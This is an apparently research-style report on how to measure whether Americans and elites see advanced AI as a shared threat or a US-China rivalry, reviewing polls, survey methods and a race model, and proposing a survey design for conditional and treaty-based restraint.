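# Measuring whether publics and elites see AI as a shared threat or a rivalry

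## What is being measured, and the terms used to measure it

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers want the two countries to jointly limit that work. Whether they could depends partly on whether the publics and leaders of both countries would support limits that bind both sides. Their support depends largely on what kind of problem they think AI is.

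People who hold the shared-threat view believe that advanced AI endangers all countries, whoever builds it. They usually worry about loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop. People who hold the rivalry view see AI as a contest between countries in which the main danger is falling behind. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took a similar view in 2024 when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.

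### Two separate scales

Seeing AI as a shared threat and seeing it as a rivalry are separate beliefs, so greater fear of AI doesn't have to mean less concern about beating China. The first belief is about whether anyone can keep advanced AI under control, and the second is about what happens to the country that loses the race. A person can be pessimistic about both. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns American policymakers that the United States might lose a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) and that the race could end with humanity losing control.

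*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation in a mathematical model of two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. The variable W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, where losing the race safely is as good as winning it, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The variable C is the cost of uncontrolled AI, which falls on both states whichever of them built it. The two variables are independent, so a government can rate both high.

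Into the 1970s, foreign policy researchers placed Americans on a single line from isolationist to internationalist. Then the political scientist Eugene Wittkopf found that support for using the military abroad and support for working with other countries were separate attitudes. *The Structure of Foreign Policy Attitudes among American Leaders* (Holsti and Rosenau, 1990) combined the two to get four types of people, including hard-liners, who support military force but not cooperation, and accommodationists, who support the reverse. The scheme held up well in three surveys of more than 2,200 opinion leaders each. *The structure of foreign policy attitudes in transatlantic perspective* (Gravelle, Reifler and Scotto, 2017) found the same two dimensions among the publics of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Researchers therefore can't assume that a person's answer on one dimension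 gives their answer on the other, though the two can still be somewhat correlated, and none of this work was about AI or included China.

A questionnaire therefore needs separate questions for each scale. A recent example is *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI. It had people rate the statement that "unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity" separately from statements on military strength and international rules, and included a further item on China. Agreeing with the AI statement doesn't quite show that someone sees AI as a shared threat, because they may be picturing only Chinese development. A better measure would also have people rate the danger from AI built in their own country.

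A good measure would also use several questions, because answers to any single question are noisy and averaging over a few reduces the noise. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues found that about two-thirds of AI surveys relied on single questions.

### Unilateral, conditional and mutual restraint

Unilateral restraint means that a country slows or limits its AI development regardless of what its rivals do. Conditional restraint means that it will do so only if a named rival does the same, for example if the United States would limit its development only if China did. Mutual restraint means that both countries limit their development, either under a signed agreement or because each monitors the other. Conditional restraint is one side's position, so a country can hold it for years without reaching mutual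 restraint.

The model of Roussel and colleagues shows how much more it takes to pause alone. They assume that a state which wins by racing runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that a state which wins after pausing runs none. A state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and better to pause while its rival races when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

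Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), P is the state's chance of winning if both sides behave alike, and B is the boost from racing against a rival that has paused. B equals (1 − s) divided by a measure of technological uncertainty.

For two equally capable states with a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty (0.1), the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9, counting a safe win as 1. So if people put the harm from uncontrolled AI (C) at five times the value of winning, each state should stop if it expects the other to stop, and race if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues call this the Trust world. Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, so pollsters need to measure the sense of rivalry as well as the fear. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the model treats each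 state as a single decision-maker, gives both the same C and has them choose only once.

Public argument often blurs these distinctions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Neither condition concerned China's conduct. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, attacked the idea as a unilateral halt that would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Poll respondents asked about slowing AI can similarly differ over what they think they are agreeing to.

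### Four combinations of belief

Crossing the two scales gives four combinations. The policies below are those we would logically expect people in each group to support, but whether they actually do is an empirical question.

| Fear of AI | Sense of rivalry | Policy to expect |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mutual restraint, and perhaps unilateral restraint if no deal is on offer |
| High | High | Conditional restraint with strict checks on the rival; possibly racing if a deal looks hopeless |
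| Low | High | Racing, and keeping chips and know-how from the rival |
| Low | Low | Ordinary domestic rules on things like jobs and fraud; little interest in a treaty |

Three of the four positions have recognisable supporters among experts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which combines low fear with high rivalry. Its adherents expect the first country with superintelligence to overpower all others and keep its AI under control. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect equally powerful AI but think nobody will control it, so they see little value in finishing first. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country a decisive military lead or wiping anyone out, and most of them belong in the bottom row. No doctrine covers people who are high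 on both scales, although Amadori and colleagues say that many experts hedge. This group may be the most important to track, because their answer should change with what they expect China to do.

A careless pollster can also misread the low-fear, high-rivalry group. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote at length, would offer China a deal on non-proliferation and safety once it was clear that the United States would win. He could honestly tell a pollster that he supports an AI agreement with China, but he would mean something quite different from a person who wants both countries to stop now.

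### How to read a poll

The first thing to check is how the respondents were recruited. For a probability sample, pollsters start from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all home addresses, and pick people at random, so that each person has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers. Online surveys can use either kind of sample, since pollsters can recruit people at random by address and then interview them on the web (American Association for Public Opinion Research [AAPOR], 2022). Opt-in samples are worse at estimating what a whole population is like, Langer (2026) told the association's conference, and AI research relies on them heavily. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues examined, 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. Opt-in panels are weaker evidence about what share of a country believes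 something, but they are still useful for survey experiments, which compare randomly assigned groups who read different texts.

Pollsters then weight the answers. If people over 65 make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the sample, each of their answers counts double. According to Newsday, the baseline usually comes from census figures, but weighting cannot guarantee a representative sample. It corrects only for traits that the pollster measures. If a panel's volunteers are unusually comfortable with technology, a poll about AI may remain skewed even after adjusting for age and education.

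The margin of error describes how far a poll result may be from the true figure because pollsters interviewed a sample rather than everyone. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n) for a simple random sample of n people. With 1,000 people, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, which means that if pollsters drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 3.1 points of the true figure. Subgroups have larger margins. For 200 people the margin is 6.9 points, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), so a striking result among Republicans or young people may rest on little evidence. The difference between two separate polls of 1,000 people also has a larger margin, of about 4.4 points. The margin of error does not apply to opt-in polls. Some firms publish a "credibility interval" for those polls, which looks the same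 but depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

Even for a good sample, the margin of error doesn't include errors caused by the questions. "Should the United States slow AI development to make it safer?" becomes a trade-off question, one that makes people choose between two goods, only when "even if China does not" is added. Without those words, a yes doesn't show support for unilateral restraint. The order of questions can also affect answers. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a question about crime rates that changes how safe people say they feel a moment later. A question about Chinese spying could similarly affect answers to a question about an AI treaty that comes just after it. Many respondents have also never thought about the subject, and some will give a non-attitude, an answer made up on the spot. A "don't know" option lets them avoid doing so, but only 11% of the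 AI questions in the review's database had one.

Who paid for a survey also matters. Most research on sponsorship comes from medicine, where industry funding is associated with conclusions that favour industry. Dreksler and colleagues think survey readers should watch for the same pattern, including results that a sponsor never published. The Future of Life Institute both campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and runs polls on it, and two of the seven people behind the Roussel model are affiliated with it. The polls may still be accurate, but this is a good reason to read the full questionnaire before the press release.

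### Who counts as an elite

Elite views matter because leaders, not publics, sign treaties. Saunders (2021), in *Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy*, starts from a definition of elites as the few decision makers at the top of social and political structures. She separates foreign policy elites, who have relevant expertise or control foreign policy resources, from general elites, whose power lies elsewhere. For AI, the relevant people are government officials, legislators, scientists and the leaders of AI companies. Company leaders would normally count as general elites, but it makes sense to include them because they run the laboratories that any limit on AI would bind. The groups also overlap, since people move between business, government and research.

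Polling elites is hard because there are few of them, they are busy, and their staff keep strangers away. Vis and Stolwijk (2020), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, found response rates from 10% to 90% in earlier studies of politicians. A low rate matters less if those who refuse resemble those who answer. Elite surveys are scarce, but the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, has surveyed American foreign policy opinion leaders since 1978, including staff in Congress and executive agencies, academics and journalists. The views of staff may differ from those of a president, though, and a frank survey of China's top leadership is hard to imagine.

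Researchers mostly study elites through what they say and sign, from speeches and strategy papers to international agreements. These records are dated and anyone can check them, but officials choose their public words for an audience. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021), a post on a political science blog, reports that elites were more willing to join studies when promised anonymity, so some presumably have opinions they would not put their names to.

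### The order of work

The report starts with American polls because they are the most numerous. They cover the danger of AI, competition with China, treaties, and restraint that depends on China doing the same. Survey experiments then test how much a frame, a way of presenting an issue that stresses one side of it, changes people's answers. In 2025, Dreksler and colleagues still listed the effect of talk of an AI race on support for cooperation as an open question. The report next compares people's fear of catastrophe with their hawkishness, their preference for pressure and military strength over compromise. It then adds polls from China and other countries, and uses tests for non-attitudes to check how many of the answers reflect real opinions.

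The study of elites begins with government statements and agreements, then moves to scientists, companies and unofficial dialogues, in which experts from rival countries talk without negotiating for their governments. With evidence on both publics and leaders, researchers can examine which one follows the other. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which sought a mutual halt to American and Soviet nuclear weapons, is a past case with a known outcome. Predicting support for mutual restraint on AI comes last because it draws on all the earlier work.

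## Asking Americans about AI danger and about competition with China

Some American pollsters ask about fear of AI and rivalry with China separately, so people can say they care about both. Others use trade-off questions, which make people choose. When asked separately, about eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half give the same weight to competing with China. When made to choose, large majorities prefer caution to speed, but the size of the majority depends a lot on what the pollster includes in each option.

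### Asking about danger and competition separately

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel about both AI danger and competition with China on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the margin of error as 2.9 points. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of 2.1 points, and weighting probably accounts for most of the difference. The two organisations funded the centre's July survey, according to *Survey Methodology* (AP-NORC, 2026), and presumably this one too.

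In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI development in the United States was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The poll also asked how important various goals should be for the government. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the poll, reports that about 8 in 10 adults called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important. A similar share said this of protecting workers, roughly half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast (76% against 54%), but the two parties gave human control similar importance. Republicans were more likely to rate competition with countries like China highly.

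The human control item is easy to agree with, since hardly anyone wants AI out of control, and a high rating doesn't measure how likely people think losing control is. The China item is weak because some people may want American companies to beat China without thinking that's the government's job.

Quinnipiac University asked about danger more directly in a poll released on September 30. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's live interviewers call random phone numbers, and its May survey sampled 1,316 adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The September poll came soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have increased concern.

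That 73% includes people with quite different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked them to pick the greater worry, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. People who fear a Chinese cyberattack belong in the 52%, and that fear fits the rivalry view at least as well as the shared-threat view. The 33% comes closer to measuring fear of losing control of AI, but it probably undercounts the people who have that fear, because respondents could choose only one answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

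Quinnipiac also gave respondents four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. It found that 30% wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither result measures support for unilateral restraint, because respondents could assume that China would slow down too.

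The best recent source on the sense of rivalry is a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from its own panel, conducted June 22–28, 2026. It asked how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22% answered extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that the share choosing one of the top two answers, 43% overall, was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and 56% among people over 65 and 26% among those under 30.

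Pew and AP-NORC both counted answers of "extremely" or "very" important and got similar results. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 79% of adults call it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. This is consistent with Pew's result, which rises from 43% to 77% if we include "somewhat important" answers. So most Americans would like their country to lead, but fewer than half feel strongly about it.

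Pew also asked which country was more advanced in AI. More respondents chose China (36%) than the United States (12%), while 18% called them about equal and 33% weren't sure, a sign that many people may not have firm opinions on this. The belief that China is ahead complicates some of the trade-off questions discussed below.

### How many people hold both views

Published totals don't show how many people are worried about AI and also want to beat China. Take the two AP-NORC shares. Human control is at about 80%. The Associated Press describes competing with China only as slightly under half, so let's use 47%. If the two shares are a and b, the share of people who rated both goals highly must satisfy

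max(0, a + b − 100%) ≤ both ≤ min(a, b)

Here a and b add up to 127%, which is 27 points over 100%, so at least 27% of people must be in both groups. The overlap can't be bigger than the smaller group, so it is at most 47%. The table gives the size of each group in the two extreme cases.

| Rated highly important | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals | 27% | 47% |
| Human control only | 53% | 33% |
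| Competing with China only | 20% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 20% |

In the first case, people who care only about human control outnumber those who care about both by almost two to one, while in the second, people who care about both are the largest group. The same totals could therefore describe two very different electorates, and the second would probably want stricter checks in any deal with China. If the two opinions were unrelated, 38% of people would hold both (80% of 47%), but we are trying to find out whether they are related. Sampling error widens the range. If both shares were 2.9 points too high, the smallest possible overlap would be about 21%.

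In the Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 79% thought it important to be ahead of other countries. Because these shares add up to 159%, at least 59% must have held both opinions. Most of those who chose caution therefore also cared about competition.

Respondent-level data, meaning each person's answers to every question, show exactly how many people gave a particular combination of answers. *The Argument*, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and that 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. From those totals alone, the share who expected extinction but didn't name AI could be anywhere from 21% to 27%. Jain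 counted the individual answers and found that it was 25%. About 2% of voters therefore both expected extinction and named AI, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, 6% named AI, so people who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than voters overall to treat it as a top issue.

Most pollsters publish breakdowns of their results, but these rarely show how people's views on AI danger relate to their views on competition with China. The AI Policy Institute's 82-page *AI Crosstabs* (2026) splits answers by gender, party, race, education, past vote and age, but not by answers to other questions. AP-NORC offers public-use data files, which could let a researcher count how many respondents both fear AI and want to compete with China. A RAND survey has made it possible to compare fear of AI catastrophe with hawkishness on China among the same people.

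### Making people choose

A trade-off question avoids part of this problem. If its two options really do conflict, it shows which view people put first, though not how many people hold both.

Fox News (2025) polled 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran the survey together and picked names at random from a national voter file. On the last question, about the top priority for American AI policy, 80% chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations."

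The two options in that question conflict less than they appear to. The careful option doesn't imply that the United States would fall behind, so a voter could choose it and still expect the country to stay ahead. "Effects within the United States" could also mean lost jobs or higher electricity bills. Just before this question, Fox News had asked whether AI would increase income inequality and who should regulate AI, which may have led voters to think about domestic problems.

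In a survey of 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked about stricter AI rules that might mean giving up the lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred the stricter rules and that more Republicans supported than opposed regulation on those terms. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, majorities wanted both to keep America's lead and to slow China's progress. Swartz interprets this to mean that voters care about both safety and competition with China, and that most put safety first when they must choose.

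Of the trade-off questions here, this one comes closest to measuring support for unilateral restraint. But stricter rules are much weaker than a pause, and people may have understood the possible loss of the lead as a remote risk. Fox News and Change Research also both assumed that the United States was ahead, but only 12% of adults told Pew they believed it was. The choice is much easier for someone who thinks China is already ahead.

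Gallup's question about safety rules also posed a trade-off, between keeping the rules and developing AI faster. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The question didn't mention China, so "slower" meant slower than otherwise, and respondents had to work out for themselves whether a rival would gain. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so someone who mainly wants companies to protect personal data could have chosen to keep the rules.

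The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026. It introduced one question by saying that some leaders wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors" while some officials feared national security risks from unreviewed models. According to its *AI Toplines* (2026), 69% then chose a focus on safety review and 19% a focus on AI opportunity. The safety option had an advantage because it listed vivid dangers, including cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, while the opportunity option offered only quick development by American companies and no new review requirements.

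The institute's 2024 polling is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much the cautious option can change. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The pollsters described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which would appeal to hawks too. In the same poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage.

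The next table compares the wordings. Its last column leaves out people who chose neither side, because pollsters differ in how readily they accept "not sure" as an answer. The table also includes a second Fox News poll, of 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, 2026, described in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

| Poll | Cautious option | What stood against it | Result | Caution among those who chose |
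|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to address risks at home | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and others | 80–19 | 81% |
| Balara, Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest | Promoting innovation | 80–19 | 81% |
| Swartz, Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter AI rules | Possibly giving up the lead to China | Majority for rules | – |
| Vigers and Lall, Gallup, 2025 | Keeping rules on safety and data security | Developing AI as fast as possible | 80–9 | 90% |
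| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government review of advanced models before release | Helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69–19 | 78% |
| TIME, AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Using the US lead to stop any country building powerful AI | Outpacing China to gain a decisive advantage | 50–23 | 68% |

Support for caution is highest in the Gallup question, where the alternative was giving up safety rules and no rival was mentioned. It is lowest in the 2024 question, which named China and made the cautious option an ambitious plan to police the whole world. The samples also differ (adults, registered voters and likely voters), so we can't say how much of the gap comes from any one difference in wording.

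Mentioning China may affect age groups differently, even though the overall result was 80–19 in both Fox News polls. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December, when the question mentioned China, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose caution. In May, when the question didn't mention China, 88% of voters over 65 chose to protect the public, compared with 66% of those under 30. My best guess is that older voters are cautious about AI in general but also care more about beating China, which would fit Pew's age figures.

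The sponsors' aims do little to explain these poll results. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for more caution in AI development, but its 2026 question found a smaller majority for caution than those of Fox News and Gallup. Gallup found 80% support for slowing down, though its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that exists to strengthen American competitiveness in technology and had no obvious reason to want that result. Sponsorship is more likely to affect which questions get asked. The AI Policy Institute, for example, asked people whether they agreed or disagreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI, without mentioning any downside, and 86% agreed.

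AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) explains that the respondents came from opt-in web panels, so its stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't have the usual meaning. The institute points to a 2023 test in which the polling firm YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions with the same wording and got similar answers. The similar answers are some evidence that the panel is sound, but they can't show that the wording is fair.

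### Which results survive a change of wording

One of the most stable findings is that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC put the share at 64%. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gave 71% for an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The polls used different samples and partly different wordings, but those that reported the share who thought AI was moving too slowly all put it at 8% or less.

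Polls also consistently find that Americans prefer safety rules to speed. The cautious option was more popular in every trade-off in the table, and Quinnipiac found 86% in favour and 9% against making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The exact percentages are much less reliable, and so are any trends drawn from them. For instance, the institute's 75% in 2024 and 69% in 2026 came from questions with different options on both sides.

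How afraid Americans say they are depends heavily on the question. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, but only 27% told *The Argument* that extinction was likely. The two figures are compatible, because a person can be concerned about something they think has a 5% chance of happening. Campaigners can make the public look panicked or calm by choosing which figure to quote.

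Support for stopping AI development is even more fragile. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research showed that such systems were safe. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. Citing only the first result to show that most voters want to ban more powerful AI would therefore be badly misleading.

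Pollsters can also produce a large majority for the rivalry side. The institute asked the same voters which goal they prioritised more in AI policy, and 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. That split is close to the 69–19 result for safety review, and at least 40% of the sample must have chosen the winning option both times. Both losing options gave AI companies more freedom, which suggests that many people were voting against the companies.

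The party figures support that reading. Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to choose strategic advantage (77% to 74%), although Pew found Republicans 20 points ahead on the importance of American leadership. Question order may also have contributed, since this question follows two about keeping American AI away from foreign adversaries in the printed questionnaire. The Republican lead on competition does appear in AP-NORC's and Pew's separate questions, where people weren't choosing between China and Silicon Valley.

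Almost all of these trade-offs also leave China free to keep developing AI at full speed. The exception is the 2024 question about stopping every country, but in that question the United States imposed the limits from a position of strength, without China's agreement. Voters who would slow American AI if China slowed down too could not express that view.

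## Asking Americans about treaties, and about restraint if China does the same

Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he worries China would gain an advantage, even as leaders of AI companies call for a slowdown. Voters who share his worry might still accept limits that also applied to China.

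Pollsters have rarely asked Americans about AI treaties or about restraint if China does the same. About two-thirds of Americans support a pause on advanced AI when the question doesn't mention other countries, and about three-quarters support an international treaty banning autonomous weapons. But none of the polls found so far includes a question on whether Americans would limit advanced AI if China did the same, or on how much their answer depends on being able to catch China cheating.

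### Acting alone

Poll questions about pausing AI usually don't mention other countries. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 adults supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The same share thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67% in favour of pausing work on systems that outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", with 16% against and 17% not sure. The wording of the Verasight question probably raised support a little, because it mentioned experts who had proposed a pause and none who opposed it.

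Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's report on the Future of Life Institute survey, reproduces the descriptions that respondents read. These named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all American, as companies working on advanced AI. Respondents therefore probably pictured American companies stopping, and may never have considered that Chinese companies might continue.

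The same survey suggests that many people would have had mixed feelings if they had thought about it. Sixty-six percent of respondents said possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 59% said competing with other countries was a good reason to develop it, so at least 25% must have given both answers. Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about current AI. Among the 24% who scored highest, 79% accepted the extinction argument and 65% the competition argument, so at least 44% of that group held both views. Among the 15% who scored lowest, anywhere from 1% to 48% could have held both. People who hold both views are the obvious candidates to support restraint if China does the same, but the published results include no question that offered that option.

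Support for restraint is less certain when a question mentions the risk of falling behind. Swartz reported that a majority favored stricter AI rules despite that risk. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September 2026 Politico poll in which Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Slowing down is a bigger step than adopting stricter rules, which may explain the difference.

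### Treaties and international oversight

The closest thing to a poll on an AI treaty is one on lethal autonomous weapons, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults from July and August 2025. Of those surveyed, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with an international agency to enforce the ban. Support was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats. Overall support had been 81% in 2024.

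Before answering, respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against the treaty, which experts on both sides had reviewed. One opposing argument was that the treaty would constrain the United States and its allies, which could give enemies an advantage. Each opposing argument convinced 60–64% of respondents, while each argument in favour, including the danger of such weapons getting out of control, convinced 74–81%. At least 34% (60% + 74% − 100%) must therefore have found both the argument about enemies and an argument in favour convincing.

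The briefing makes the answers better informed but less typical, since most voters will never read a balanced summary of a treaty. The result is best taken as an estimate of what Americans would think after an unusually fair debate. The survey also used opt-in panels and didn't name China. Most importantly for verification, respondents judged the treaty and the enforcement agency as a package, so nobody can tell how much support the agency added. The United States would also give up more by limiting advanced AI than by banning one type of weapon, because the same AI systems have many civilian uses.

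The AI Policy Institute found much lower support for a milder form of cooperation. In its June 2026 survey, 55% of likely voters supported coordinating AI standards with allies and 26% opposed it. Of the 15 measures that the institute compared by party, this one had the least support among both Democrats (55%) and Republicans (49%). Technical standards are a dull subject, and the institute's respondents hadn't read a briefing in favour of them, so the lower support doesn't show that Americans prefer treaties with rivals to standards with allies.

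*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults about which institutions they would trust with advanced AI. The survey ran in March and April 2025 through the RAND Corporation's American Life Panel, with answers weighted to match the national population. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of having a responsible entity monitor the most capable systems at 6 or higher. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who picked an institution, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

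Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. But people who distrust every institution on the list would also choose it, and they might well oppose a treaty. The paper concludes that Americans are broadly open to oversight that goes beyond a single country, which seems a bit too confident given that "none of the above" was the most popular answer.

The paper's regression is more informative. It estimates how each attitude relates to people's choice of institution, holding the other attitudes, age, sex and income constant. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring AI, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 1.23 times as high (e^0.208). For each extra point of concern about China leading in AI, the odds of choosing the US government were about 1.14 times as high (e^0.135), which makes them about 3.4 times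 as high for the most concerned people as for the least concerned, nine points apart. Concern about China had no clear relationship with choosing a multinational partnership. It therefore seems to go with a preference for American control, but not clearly with opposition to international bodies. However, respondents may have imagined a partnership of allies, and the survey didn't ask whether they would let China join.

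The table sets these results against five versions of a proposal to limit advanced AI.

| Version | What polls show |
|---|---|
| The United States acts alone | 64–67% for a pause when the question doesn't mention other countries (Future of Life Institute, Verasight); a split public or a majority for caution when it mentions falling behind (Goddard, Swartz) |
| The United States acts if China does | No poll found |
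| Both countries sign a treaty | No poll found on advanced AI; 74% for an international ban on autonomous weapons (Program for Public Consultation) |
| The treaty includes verification, meaning checks on whether each side complies | No poll found that compares a treaty with and without checks |
| The United States suspects China of cheating | No poll found |

The table doesn't show that support rises from 64% to 74% when other countries join in, because the questions cover different technologies and only the Maryland respondents read arguments first.

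### Why a treaty question isn't enough

Suppose a pollster asks, "Do you support a treaty between the United States and China to limit advanced AI?" and 70% say yes. Unilateral restrainers will mostly say yes, because the treaty gives them the American limits they want and Chinese limits as well. Conditional restrainers will say yes too. If u and c are the shares of the two groups, the pollster has learned only that

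u + c = 70%

This fits an electorate with 60% unilateral and 10% conditional restrainers, in which most voters would still want American limits if China left the treaty. It fits one with 10% unilateral and 60% conditional restrainers equally well, but there support would fall to 10% if China left. A president deciding whether to keep to a failing treaty would face very different pressures in the two cases.

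The real total is harder to interpret. Some people will say yes because they like the idea of talks and expect nothing to come of them. Others, like Aschenbrenner, want a deal only once the United States is clearly winning. A few people who favor unilateral restraint might say no because they think years of negotiation would delay action at home.

### A design that separates the groups

A better survey describes one policy and changes only the conditions around it. The policy could be that "the US government would stop American companies from training AI systems more powerful than today's best for five years". Respondents would then say whether they support it, oppose it or are not sure under each of these conditions:

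- **Alone:** The United States would do this whether or not China did the same.
- **Matched:** Suppose it is certain that China has stopped too. The United States would keep its limit for as long as China did.
- **Treaty:** Both countries would sign a treaty containing this limit.
- **Verified treaty:** The treaty would also let international inspectors visit large data centres in both countries.
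- **Suspected cheating:** The verified treaty is in force. American intelligence agencies suspect, but cannot prove, that China is secretly training a banned system. The United States would keep its limit while inspectors investigated.

Pollsters attached similar conditions to questions about a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. The matched version tells people to assume that China has stopped. Without that assumption, someone who liked matching limits but expected China to cheat would say no, and the pollster would mistake them for someone who wants to race. The plain treaty version lets people doubt that China would comply, so the drop in support from the matched version to the treaty roughly measures distrust, although it also reflects a dislike of treaties in general.

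The pollster can ask each person about all five versions or assign each person one version at random. Asking about all five shows individual patterns, such as who opposes acting alone but supports matching China. It also measures differences between versions precisely, because each person is compared with themselves. The main drawback is that earlier questions affect later answers. Someone who has just supported acting alone may feel obliged to support everything else, and someone who has just read about Chinese cheating will still be suspicious when answering the next question. Respondents may also notice that only the part about China changes and guess what the researchers expect.

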